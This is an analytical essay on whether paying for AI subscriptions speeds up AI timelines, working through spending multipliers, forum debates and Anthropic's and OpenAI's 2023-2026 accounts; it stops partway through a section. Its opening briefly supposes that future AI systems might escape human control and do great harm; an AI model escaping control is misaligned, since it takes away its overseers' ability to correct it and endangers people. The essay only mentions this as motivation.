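# Does paying for AI services speed up AI timelines?

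## The question and what is needed to answer it

Someone pays $20 a month for ChatGPT and finds it useful. They also think that AI systems may become capable enough to do enormous harm, perhaps by escaping human control, and they want the world to have more time to prepare. Their money goes to OpenAI, which is building such systems, so they have reason to ask whether paying makes those systems arrive sooner.

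AI timelines are estimates of when AI systems will reach a stated level of capability, such as doing most office work as well as a trained person. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. The worry is that customers' money helps these labs reach that level sooner.

Paying for AI services probably does speed up AI timelines. One subscriber's effect is far too small to notice, but customers have a larger effect together. Sales now cover most of Anthropic's operating costs, which weakens the common argument that customers hardly matter because labs run on investors' money. That argument seems to describe Anthropic fairly in 2023, but even where a lab does rely on investors, that doesn't settle the question.

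### From a payment to an earlier date

The worry depends on a chain of four claims:

1. A payment raises the lab's revenue.
2. Higher revenue raises the lab's spending on frontier AI, either because the lab spends the money itself or because investors see the sales and put in more of their own.
3. Higher spending speeds up research.
4. Faster research shortens timelines.

To estimate how many days a payment brings the date forward, one multiplies the payment by the extra revenue per dollar paid, the extra spending per dollar of revenue, the extra research per dollar of spending, and the days of acceleration per unit of extra research. If any of these is zero, the payment has no effect on the date. The extra spending per dollar of revenue, called the spending multiplier, can be less than one if the lab saves some of the money, or more than one if sales attract investors.

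A new subscription usually raises a lab's revenue, but it may not when the lab is short of chips, because the new subscriber may use capacity that another paying customer would have used. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT subscriptions because of such a shortage. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Michigan Public (2026) that the paywall helped OpenAI keep up with demand and that "we weren't even trying to make money". He called the revenue a "really nice side effect". His account is good evidence of why OpenAI began charging, but it doesn't show what the money does now that about 50 million people subscribe.

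The later steps are less obvious. More money pays for more chips and staff, but it may not produce ideas at the same rate. And a lab that moves faster may only reach a point that a competitor would have reached in the same month anyway.

### What the money is called

Following a payment from revenue to spending takes a little bookkeeping, and some of the words mislead people who meet them in headlines.

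Compute is the chips, data centres and power that a lab uses to build its models (training) and run them for users (serving, or inference). Grandhi (2026), in *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, of which $2.4 billion supported paying customers. The other $6.5 billion covered everything else, including training. The split matters because a customer's payment first covers the cost of serving that customer, and only the remainder can help build the next model.

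Revenue is a company's booked sales over a period. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so in a fast-growing company it can be much higher than the year's actual revenue. Anthropic's run rate was $4 billion in July 2025 and above $9 billion by January 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* (2026), and the company told investors to expect more than $50 billion by the end of July. Its booked revenue for the first half of 2026 was about $16.3 billion. Both figures can be accurate, but dividing a year's spending by a run rate makes customers look more important than they were in that year.

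Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic's landmark IPO* (2026) reports from the company's filing that Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026. An operating loss is the amount by which the costs of running the business exceed revenue, before financing charges. The filing also shows a net loss of $80.7 billion, most of which is an accounting charge. Anthropic had issued bonds that convert into its shares, and when the shares became more valuable, it had to record the rise as a loss. The operating loss is the figure to use here because the net loss would greatly overstate how much investors were paying for. It comes to about four cents per dollar of revenue.

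In a funding round, a company sells new shares to investors at an agreed price. Its valuation is that price multiplied by its total number of shares. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026), Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money. The new investors therefore got about 6.7% of the company. Existing shareholders then owned a slightly smaller part of it, which investors call dilution.

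### "They would just sell more stock"

Brendan Long gave the best version of the reply about investors in an answer to *How should one feel morally about using chatbots*, a question on LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI risk write. Long argued that if OpenAI needed another billion dollars, it would sell a billion dollars' worth of stock. A $20 subscription probably makes that stock a little more valuable, but OpenAI would raise the same billion without it, so the only effect is that existing shareholders suffer less dilution.

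For example, if Anthropic's customers had spent more in spring 2026 and investors had therefore valued the company 10% higher before the May round, the same $65 billion would have bought about 6.2% of the company instead of 6.7%. The founders and early backers would have been richer, but the budget for chips would have been the same.

The answer depends on whether a lab decides how much it needs and raises that sum, or raises as much as investors will give it. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 suggests the latter. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) describes how the company first proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share, then sold more shares than planned at $83, raising more capital than it would have on the earlier terms. One listing is weak evidence, and it doesn't show how much of the investor demand came from Anthropic's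 sales, but raising more when demand was higher is hard to reconcile with a fixed target.

The listing also makes the usual wording of the reply out of date. Venture capital is money from funds that specialise in young private companies. Anthropic's new shareholders include the general public and seven technology companies, including Google and Nvidia, which agreed to buy $26 billion of shares alongside the public sale. OpenAI is still private and is unlikely to list before 2027, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

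Even if Long's argument is right, it covers only the step from revenue to spending. It leaves open whether extra spending speeds up research and whether faster research changes the date. If the spending multiplier is zero, those steps do not matter and Long is right, but if it is merely small, they still have to be worked out.

### Why the average share does not answer the question

Even if investors cover most of a lab's costs, it doesn't follow that customers make no difference. The mistake in the cruder version of the reply is to treat the share of a lab's spending that all payments together cover (an average) as if it were the change that one more payment causes (a marginal effect).

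Two invented labs, Alder and Birch, each spend $10 billion a year. Alder gets $9 billion from investors and $1 billion from customers. Its researchers have planned far more experiments than it can afford, so Alder spends whatever comes in. If a customer pays an extra $100, Alder spends $100 more on AI development, even though customers cover only a tenth of its budget.

Birch gets its entire $10 billion budget from customers, but the chipmakers have sold out for the year and every data centre that Birch could rent is full. An extra $100 from a customer therefore goes into the bank, and its marginal effect is zero, at least until more chips are available.

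Now suppose that Alder's investors base their funding on its sales, adding nine dollars for each dollar that customers pay. Then the extra $100 leads to $1,000 of extra spending, a multiplier of ten. In this case, the lab's reliance on investors makes a customer's payment count for more, although it was supposed to excuse the subscriber.

Real labs are less clear-cut, and Anthropic in late 2026 resembles both in some ways. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, points out that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. In this respect Anthropic seems to resemble Birch. Revenue from customers was covering its spending while most of the investors' money stayed in the bank, so another $20 is unlikely to have changed what Anthropic bought that month.

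Anthropic had also promised to spend far more than it held in cash. Grandhi counts nearly $266 billion in fixed or minimum compute commitments, which are contracts to buy or lease compute in future years, and about $321 billion in signed leases that had yet to begin. The cash would cover less than a quarter of this. Anthropic can meet such contracts only from future sales or new investment, and Mowshowitz expects it to need still more compute. So a customer's payment may have little effect on what the company buys this month and more effect on how much compute it can risk ordering for later years. The share of costs that customers cover does not measure either effect.

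### How the dispute began

OpenAI started charging for ChatGPT early in 2023, and in March it gave subscribers access to GPT-4, then its most capable model. People who feared rapid progress in AI now had to decide whether to subscribe.

That spring, a LessWrong user wrote that GPT-4 was very useful for work and that familiarity with it might help with a later career in AI safety, but that paying for it felt like adding one raindrop to a dangerous flood. The user planned to give the same amount each month to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, and to think of the subscription as costing $40. The user asked whether this was indefensible.

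Most respondents were not very worried. One called the effect completely negligible, given how popular ChatGPT already was. Another said that OpenAI was not really short of funds. A third suggested that paying might slow AI development. If GPT-4 was already earning billions, OpenAI's executives might see less reason to risk rushing out a successor, and heavy use by subscribers might tie up chips that researchers wanted.

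Grandhi reports that models released within the previous six months brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the September quarter of 2026. A lab that stops releasing new models soon loses income, so a good income is unlikely to make it slow down. The argument that serving customers takes chips away from research is stronger, because the two do compete for the same hardware, though a lab with good sales can order more.

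On the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good with their time and money, a post from the same period listed reasons for and against a boycott without choosing a side. The reasons for a boycott were that boycotters would avoid paying a company that might cause a catastrophe, would be more credible when warning others, and would follow the example of animal rights activists who give up meat and climate activists who give up flying. The reasons against were that focusing on personal purchases might distract from changing policy, that people trying to make AI safe need to understand it, and that the tools might help users earn more and give more away. One commenter thought the subscriptions didn't matter because most of the money would come from Microsoft putting the models into all its products.

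The relaxed answers were reasonable for 2023. Anthropic's revenue that year was $41 million, by Grandhi's figures. Thirty months later, it was booking more than that every day. Many people have kept repeating the 2023 argument, but an argument that depends on a lab's sales being small has to be checked again for each lab and each year.

### Too small to matter?

The effect is "negligible" in the sense that it is very small. The word can also mean that there is no effect, on the grounds that no lab has ever changed a plan over $20.

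The fact that labs buy chips in large lots makes the second claim tempting, but it doesn't change the average effect of a subscription. Suppose a lab orders another $3 million rack of chips each time its yearly sales rise by $3 million. A subscriber who pays $240 a year almost certainly makes no difference to the number of racks, but there is a 1 in 12,500 chance that the subscription pushes sales past the next threshold and the lab orders a whole extra rack. On average that is $240 worth of chips, the same as if the lab had bought them by the dollar. This reasoning works only if the lab's orders follow its sales. If a lab sets its budget without regard to revenue, the average effect is zero. The answer therefore depends on the size of the spending multiplier.

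Fifty million people paying $20 a month each spend $1 billion a month in total. If each payment had exactly no effect, the $1 billion would have none either, and hardly anyone believes that. In the thread where Long replied, another user, Alexei, objected that one subscription's worth of influence is all the leverage a consumer ever has. That is correct, and it is a reason to measure the leverage, but it doesn't make the leverage large.

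Some people in these threads object to paying AI labs regardless of the effects. The person whose question Long and Alexei answered compared it to eating at the best restaurant in town when its owner killed your family and got away with it. You would not eat there, whether or not your absence reduced his income. No estimate of the spending multiplier could refute this moral position, but the position implies nothing about timelines.

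For everyone else, a very small effect still has to be weighed against what is at stake. One answer in the 2023 discussion multiplied a minute increase in the risk of catastrophe by the number of people who might ever live, which can give an alarming result. But that number also multiplies the value of reducing the risk, which a subscriber could help do by donating the $240 a year instead or through some of the work they do with the tool. Raising the stakes therefore doesn't change which option is better. That depends on how much the payment does per dollar compared with the alternatives.

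Forum users have long suspected that a small donation would easily make up for paying for an AI subscription. In *Boycott OpenAI*, a LessWrong thread from 2024, one commenter put the donation needed to make up for a ChatGPT subscription at less than $1 a month. Under *Jacob Watts's quick takes* on the Effective Altruism Forum, another thought that $10 a year to a fund for reducing long-term risks would more than cover it. Neither showed how they reached their figure. The LessWrong commenter described the belief as strongly held but not justified. When asked why the ratio of donation to subscription should be 1 to 24, the other commenter replied that they hadn't really thought about it and weren't going to.

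## How much of frontier development sales pay for

Frontier labs' accounts can show whether the labs depend on investors' money. An income statement lists a lab's revenue and its operating costs, which are mostly compute, staff and marketing. Revenue divided by operating costs is the share of those costs that sales cover. If a lab reports only its revenue and operating loss, its operating costs are the sum of the two.

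In 2025, for example, Anthropic had revenue of $4.59 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion. Its costs were therefore $12.65 billion. Revenue covered 36% of that, and investors and lenders had to supply the other 64%.

This share is an average, so it can show whether the claim that "labs live on investors' money" is true of a particular lab in a particular year, but not what a lab would do with one more payment.

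### Anthropic's sales caught up with its costs in 2026

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first publish a prospectus on a form called the S-1. Anthropic published its S-1 on October 26, 2026, and amended it on November 2 to add results through September.

Anthropic ran mostly on investors' money in 2023 and 2024. Financial Express lists the main figures from the first version. In 2023, Anthropic's revenue was $41 million and its operating loss was $551 million, so sales covered 7% of its costs. In 2024, revenue was $386 million and the loss was $2.98 billion, so sales covered 11%.

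The 36% for 2025 slightly understates the share of normal running costs that sales covered, because that year's costs included $1.5 billion to settle Bartz, a copyright lawsuit brought by authors. Without the settlement, the share would have been 41%.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $16.29 billion and its operating loss was $693 million, so sales covered 96% of its costs. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that second-quarter revenue rose 1,368% from a year earlier, while spending on compute and infrastructure rose 300%.

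The half-year figure combines a loss-making first quarter with a profitable second. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile that draws on the amended S-1, gives revenue of $4.73 billion for the first quarter and $11.56 billion for the second. The Tech Portal reports an operating profit of $974 million for the second quarter, so the first must have ended with a loss of about $1.67 billion. Sales therefore covered about 74% of costs in the first quarter and 109% in the second.

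In the third quarter, Anthropic returned to a small loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion, and the share of its costs covered by revenue fell to 97%. According to Sacra, the company blamed its lower margin mainly on $5 billion of short-term compute, for which it paid more than usual. Costs also included a non-cash charge of about $2 billion for matching charitable donations. Without that charge, the share would again have been 109%.

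Customers paid for even more of the cost when it is measured in cash, because labs pay part of their operating costs in shares, which dilutes existing shareholders but uses no cash. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that Anthropic's operations generated $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, after using $1.5 billion in the same months of 2025. Sacra puts the total for the first nine months of 2026 at $6.6 billion. Customers' payments were therefore enough to cover Anthropic's day-to-day running, including training, though it may still have needed some outside money to buy long-lived equipment, which operating cash flow leaves out.

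Sales covered the cost of serving customers and most of the research, while investors paid for the small remainder. Grandhi counted $6.5 billion of compute in the first half of 2026 that did not support paying customers. Even if this compute accounted for the whole operating loss of $693 million, sales still paid for about 89% of it.

### An $80.7 billion loss that used up almost no money

Financial Express reports that $72.4 billion of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss for the same six months was the accounting charge on its convertible notes (bonds that convert into shares) and similar instruments.

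Suppose an investor lends a company $100 and can choose to take ten shares instead of repayment, when each share is worth $10. If the share price rises to $50, the company owes the investor shares worth $500. Accounting rules require the company to record a $400 loss, although it has paid out no money. When the investor takes the shares, the other shareholders own a smaller part of the company, and the company keeps the $100.

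This charge therefore grows when investors value Anthropic more highly. Hindustan Times reports that it was $1 billion in 2023, $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025, as Anthropic's valuation rose. According to Sacra, the net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, of which $94.3 billion came from this charge. The operating loss for the same period was $1.26 billion.

### How much of the investors' money Anthropic has spent

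Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's large cash balance that the company "has spent very little money". At the end of June 2026, Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, a little over $9 billion less than the $141 billion it had raised.

That is a plausible figure for the net amount investors had contributed to running the company. Anthropic's operating losses from the start of 2023 to the middle of 2026 total $12.3 billion, and some of those costs were share awards that used no cash. The balance also hardly changed over the summer. The Tech Portal puts it at $131.8 billion on September 30, after a quarter in which Anthropic had $17.5 billion of operating costs.

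But the subtraction can't show whether customers' or investors' money paid for a particular expense, such as chips, because both go into the same accounts.

The timing of Mowshowitz's comparison also makes investors look less important than they were. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 and $65 billion in May, so about two thirds of the $141 billion arrived within five months of the date the comparison uses. Any company that has just raised that much will seem to have spent little of it. Investors paid for nearly everything in 2023 and 2024, when sales covered about a tenth of costs. Without the models from those years, there would have been no product to sell in 2026.

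The calculation also leaves out what other companies spend on Anthropic's behalf. Amazon and Google build data centres with their own capital and rent them to Anthropic. Hindustan Times, citing Bloomberg, describes a newer kind of deal in which a separate company borrows money to buy chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chipmaker Broadcom backs the debt. The first of these deals raised $35 billion, none of which appears in Anthropic's bank balance.

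Unspent money can still help a company secure a data centre. A landlord building one for a single tenant wants evidence that the tenant can pay, and $131.7 billion in the bank is good evidence. According to Understanding AI, only two companies outside banking, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had more cash at the time. Mowshowitz is right about the bank balance, but it would be a mistake to infer that investors had contributed little to Anthropic's progress.

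### OpenAI still spends far more than it earns

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so its figures come from leaks and from reports of what it told investors. Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* gives the best figures, for 2024 and 2025, from audited accounts that the Financial Times independently verified. Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI's balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, was still inclined to reserve judgement because OpenAI itself had not released the figures.

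OpenAI's revenue covered 30% of its costs in 2024 ($3.7 billion of $12.48 billion) and about 38% in 2025 ($13.07 billion of about $34 billion).

OpenAI spent $19.18 billion of the 2025 total on research and development. Its other costs, such as running the models for users, marketing and administration, came to about $14.8 billion, more than its revenue. These other costs also exceeded revenue in 2024, when they were $4.67 billion. If customers' money went to them first, none was left for research in either year, and investors paid for all of it. This is a strong argument, and the best one, for the claim that investors pay for frontier development.

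This estimate depends on subtracting the cost of serving free users from what paying customers spent. In March 2026, ChatGPT had over 900 million weekly users and a little over 50 million subscribers, according to Converge Digest, so OpenAI was giving away a great deal of service. One could equally say that subscribers paid for their own use and some research, while investors paid for the free users. We can't tell from the accounts which description is right, but OpenAI had the same amount to spend either way.

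Gizmodo reports that a person familiar with OpenAI's finances told the Financial Times that its 2025 loss was closer to $8 billion, excluding costs that should not recur. Sales would then have covered about 62%. But this relies on one unnamed person's view of which costs were exceptional, and a company growing this fast tends to have exceptional costs every year.

All the figures for 2026 are unaudited. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $9.3 billion in the first quarter, so sales covered 38% of costs, the same as in 2025. Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026) puts second-quarter revenue at $6.7 billion. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* reports that revenue rose to $10 billion in the third quarter and that the operating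 loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. Sales therefore covered 40% of costs in the second quarter and 48% in the third.

The 48% is too high for a comparison with Anthropic, whose operating loss includes pay in shares. OpenAI's $10.9 billion loss leaves out $2.6 billion of such pay, according to Life.ru's *Заработали $10 млрд, потеряли почти $11 млрд*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. With it, OpenAI's third-quarter costs were $23.5 billion, and sales covered 43% of them.

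In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in cash, well under half of its operating loss. Stock compensation accounts for $2.3 billion of the difference, and companies also record many costs before they pay them. If OpenAI took in $5.7 billion from sales and its cash fell by $3.7 billion, it paid out about $9.4 billion, and sales covered 61% of that. The percentage is rough because customers may pay before or after OpenAI books the revenue.

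OpenAI expects to need outside money for years. Sacra's *OpenAI* cites a September 2026 Financial Times report that the company projected a total cash outflow of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030.

### Why the two companies' revenues are not comparable

Anthropic and OpenAI differ in how they record model sales made through another company's cloud service, such as Amazon Web Services, when the cloud company keeps a fee. This difference makes Anthropic look larger by comparison.

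Suppose a business spends $100 on Claude through Amazon, and Amazon keeps $16. Anthropic uses gross accounting, so it records the full $100 as revenue and the $16 as a cost. OpenAI uses net accounting for certain sales through partners such as Microsoft, so it records only the part it keeps. For a sale with the same price and fee, it would record $84 of revenue and no cost for the fee. Either way, the lab ends up with $84.

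The $16 is realistic, since Reuters calculated that Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of what it earns through them. The partners' cut also matters more than it used to. According to figures in Hindustan Times, sales through partners made up only 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 but 48% in the first six months of 2026.

The same difference caused some confusion about OpenAI's run rate in the autumn of 2026. Reports in late September put it at nearly $70 billion, but a few weeks later OpenAI told investors it was almost $50 billion. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the higher number came mainly from an attempt to count sales the way Anthropic does.

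The effect on the share of costs that sales cover is much smaller, because the fee is subtracted from both revenue and costs. Anthropic's fees to all its partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Subtracting that amount from both leaves revenue of about $13.6 billion and costs of $14.3 billion, so sales cover 95% of costs instead of 96%.

For OpenAI, the correction is larger and goes the other way. If the entire $20 billion difference between its two run rates comes from partners' sales, those sales are $5 billion a quarter. Adding this to both its revenue and its costs in the third quarter would raise the share from 43% to 53%. The gap between the labs therefore remains under either method of counting.

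### Google, Meta and xAI have other businesses

Google and Meta do not publish separate accounts for their frontier models, so outsiders cannot do the same calculation for them. Both earn most of their money from advertising. Google can fund its Gemini models with profits from its search engine instead of relying on investors' money, so someone who clicks on an advert in its search results helps pay for Gemini without buying any AI service.

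People conclude from the investor argument that AI customers pay for only a small part of development, and this may still be true of Google on average. Its subscriptions are a small part of a very large business, and they are hard to separate from the rest because Google builds Gemini into Search, Android, Chrome and its office software.

Meta's advertising profits apparently did not cover what it wanted to build in 2026. Hindustan Times reports that, in the week Anthropic published its S-1, Meta was trying to raise up to $95 billion.

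xAI, which makes the Grok models, merged with Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding* (2026) notes. Its research can now draw on income from rocket launches and satellite internet, and on the stock market. SpaceX raised $85.7 billion when it listed in June, according to The Tech Portal.

SpaceX also gets money from Anthropic's customers. InterCapital, citing SpaceX's prospectus, reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use its Colossus data centres, which xAI built for its own models. That is $15 billion a year, more than OpenAI's customers paid in total in 2025, though either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice. Google, which owns part of Anthropic, also competes with it and rents it computing power. Some of what a Claude subscriber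 pays therefore goes to companies building competing models, which a lab-by-lab table can't show.

### "Venture capital" is mostly something else

Anthropic's first investors funded it before it had any customers, and some of them were among the people most worried about AI. According to Sacra, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds work on AI risk, led a $124 million round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and the non-profit Center for Emerging Risk Research also invested.

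Since then, much of the money has come from companies that sell Anthropic its computing power. According to figures in Hindustan Times, Amazon has invested about $18 billion and Google about $23 billion, together 29% of the $141 billion that Anthropic had raised by mid-2026. Anthropic pays much of this back to them as rent for data centres, and critics call such arrangements circular. Microsoft likewise both invests in OpenAI and sells it computing power. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI paid Microsoft over $17.2 billion in 2025, which was more than OpenAI's total revenue. Nearly $10.5 billion of that payment was for research and development.

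Investment funds supply another large part, and many of them are not conventional venture capital funds. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026) reports that GIC, which invests for the government of Singapore, and the investment firm Coatue led the February round. Venture firms such as Sequoia and Founders Fund also took part. Four investment firms led the $65 billion round in May, but Quartz (2026) reports that large cloud companies had already promised $15 billion of it.

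Anthropic borrows too. At the end of June 2026, it owed Amazon $6.2 billion in convertible notes and had a $15 billion credit line from a group of banks. It could also issue up to $77 billion of further notes to Amazon, Broadcom and Google. Lenders want repayment with interest and gain little if the company does extremely well, so they have more reason than shareholders to ask whether customers will keep paying.

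Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) in November 2026 first raised $81.3 billion, of which about $79.4 billion went to the company and $2 billion to its co-founders for shares they sold. The banks that ran the sale then used an option to buy 147 million more shares. Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026) gives the final total as $93.5 billion, including $91.6 billion for Anthropic.

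Observer reports that in the separate $26 billion sale to seven technology companies, Google and Nvidia each invested $10 billion, AMD $2.5 billion, Microsoft, Broadcom and Micron $1 billion each, and the chipmaker TSMC $500 million. Google's $10 billion counts towards investment it had already promised Anthropic.

Anthropic received about $117.6 billion before fees from the two sales, more than three times its operating costs for the first nine months of 2026.

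OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it had closed its largest round, with $122 billion of "committed capital", which is money that investors have promised but may not yet have paid. Amazon's share was $50 billion. According to The Stack's *OpenAI*, $35 billion of that share reportedly depends on OpenAI either listing on the stock market or reaching "AGI", AI that matches people across most kinds of work, by the end of 2028. That leaves at most $87 billion free of Amazon's conditions. OpenAI raised a further $11 billion in November, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

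### Individual subscribers pay for about a fifth

Labs earn money from subscriptions, advertising and usage fees from businesses. Many of these businesses use an API, which lets their own software send requests to the model. Large customers often sign contracts that combine a fee per employee with charges for use, so subscriptions and usage fees overlap.

According to Sacra, charges for metered use brought in $26.3 billion, or 79% of Anthropic's revenue, in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions, including those that companies buy for their staff, brought in $6.9 billion. The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in those nine months. In the year to September 2026, about 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 accounted for 74% of revenue. The other 40 million or so customers spent an average of roughly $230 each that year, close to the price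 of a year on a $20 monthly plan.

OpenAI began with consumers, but its revenue is also shifting toward business customers. They brought in more than 40% of it in March 2026. Dir.bg's *OpenAI губи над 10 млрд. долара за тримесечие въпреки рекордните приходи* reports that, according to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, they accounted for most of it by November. This includes business subscriptions and API use. Advertising had reached a run rate of only $1 billion by August, about 2% of the total.

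PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers in the third quarter. That is about twice the number of subscribers OpenAI reported in March, though the two counts may not cover the same plans. If consumers brought in less than half of the quarter's $10 billion in revenue, these customers paid an average of less than $17 a month. Many may be on ChatGPT Go, a cheaper plan that costs $8 a month in the United States and has local prices elsewhere.

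Individual subscribers cover roughly a fifth of each lab's costs, judging by these figures. Anthropic's subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion in nine months, or 20% of its $34.5 billion in operating costs. OpenAI's consumers brought in at most $5 billion in the third quarter, or 21% of its $23.5 billion in costs. Both estimates are probably a little high, because Anthropic's figure includes company subscriptions and OpenAI's includes advertising. Anthropic covers more than twice the share of its costs from sales as OpenAI does, and businesses account for most of the difference.

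### Where the premise holds

| Lab and period | Revenue | Operating costs | Share covered by sales | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | $0.04 billion | $0.59 billion | 7% | S-1 |
| Anthropic, 2024 | $0.39 billion | $3.37 billion | 11% | S-1 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59 billion | $12.65 billion | 36% | S-1 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $16.98 billion | 96% | S-1 |
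| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $17.52 billion | 97% | Amended S-1 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $3.70 billion | $12.48 billion | 30% | Audited, leaked |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07 billion | $33.99 billion | 38% | Audited, leaked |
| OpenAI, first quarter of 2026 | $5.7 billion | $15.0 billion | 38% | Unaudited |
| OpenAI, second quarter of 2026 | $6.7 billion | $16.8 billion | 40% | Unaudited, without pay in shares |
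| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10.0 billion | $23.5 billion | 43% | Unaudited, with pay in shares |
| Google and Meta | No separate accounts | No separate accounts | Unknown | Mostly advertising income |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX | Part of SpaceX | Unknown | Other SpaceX income and shareholders |

The premise that labs depend on investors' money is still true of OpenAI, whose sales cover less than half of its operating costs. It was true of Anthropic until 2025 but not in the first nine months of 2026. It isn't true of Google, whose other customers fund its AI development. xAI and Meta use both revenue from other businesses and outside capital, but the available figures don't show how much comes from each.

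Investors will again be paying for a large part of Anthropic's work if its costs grow faster than its sales in 2027. The company has over $100 billion of new money and plans to spend some of it on compute and hiring. It warned in its S-1 that it expected its losses to continue.

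## What a lab keeps from one payment

Anthropic's customers paid for most of its research in the first half of 2026 because serving them had come to cost little compared with what they paid. Anthropic was spending 15 cents of every dollar of revenue on serving paying customers, down from 88 cents a year earlier.

The serving margin, which accountants call the gross margin, is the part of a payment left after the cost of serving the customer. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates it from the S-1. Serving customers cost $2.38 billion out of $16.29 billion in revenue, which left 85 cents of each dollar. Marketing and the fees paid to cloud companies that resell Claude took another 19 cents, leaving 66.

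| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | S-1 |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | S-1 |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | S-1 |
| Free access to Claude | At most $0.12 billion | At most $0.64 billion | Analyst's estimate |
| Training, research and internal use | At least $1.20 billion | At least $5.93 billion | Analyst's estimate |
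| Left from $1 after serving | 12 cents | 85 cents | Calculated from the S-1 |
| Left from $1 after serving, partner fees and marketing | 2 cents | 66 cents | Calculated from the S-1 |

Tom's Hardware set an upper limit on the cost of free access and counted the rest of the compute bill, $5.93 billion, as training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. The $5.93 billion is therefore a minimum, and it is about two thirds of Anthropic's total compute bill.

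Most of the remaining 66 cents went to building models. The finance newsletter OnlyCFO calculates in *Anthropic's S-1* that counting half of Anthropic's research and development as a cost of serving customers would lower the margin to 55.5%. Research and development must therefore have cost about 60 cents per dollar of revenue, including at least 36 cents for compute. Administration and other costs took roughly 10 cents more. Total costs came to $1.04 per dollar of revenue, an operating loss of four cents.

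OnlyCFO made that calculation to warn investors that an 85% margin overstates the profitability of a company whose sales depend on its newest models. The warning is fair, but someone worried about timelines has no reason to subtract the cost of the next model, because that is the spending they are worried about.

Little of the research compute goes into the long training run that produces a finished model. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, which draws on the accounts of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, finds that companies use most of it before that run, on things like experiments at various scales. Internal use is growing too. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. (Coding agents are AI systems that write and test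 software with little supervision.)

### How 12 cents became 85

Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold in a year while its serving costs grew 2.3-fold, partly because it had ordered its chips 12 to 18 months earlier. When demand surged, more customers competed for a fixed amount of compute. Revenue per dollar spent on compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Tom's Hardware suggests that the shortage itself held serving costs down, since Anthropic could not spend money serving customers it had no chips for.

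Many business customers also began paying more. Willison (2026), in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, describes how Anthropic stopped including a typical day's use in the price of its Enterprise plan. It now charges companies $20 per employee and bills all use on top at API prices, which are set per token, a small piece of text or code that a model reads or writes.

The margin was far worse in 2024. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap*, citing The Information, puts it at minus 94%, meaning Anthropic spent $1.94 to serve customers for every dollar they paid. The average Claude customer that year therefore left Anthropic with less money for research. The company then hoped to reach 77% by 2028, and it passed that target about two years early.

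The serving margin may not stay at 85%. Compute cost Anthropic $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*, so the third quarter cost about $9.9 billion. Revenue per dollar of compute fell to about $1.72 that quarter. That ratio covers research as well as serving, so it doesn't give the new serving margin, but it shows that the improvement had stopped for the time being.

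### Two subscribers on the same plan

The 85 and 66 cents are averages over very different customers. For example, Anthropic pays no reseller's fee when someone subscribes on its own website, and it doesn't buy more advertising because of one more subscriber. How much that person uses Claude has a much larger effect on what Anthropic keeps.

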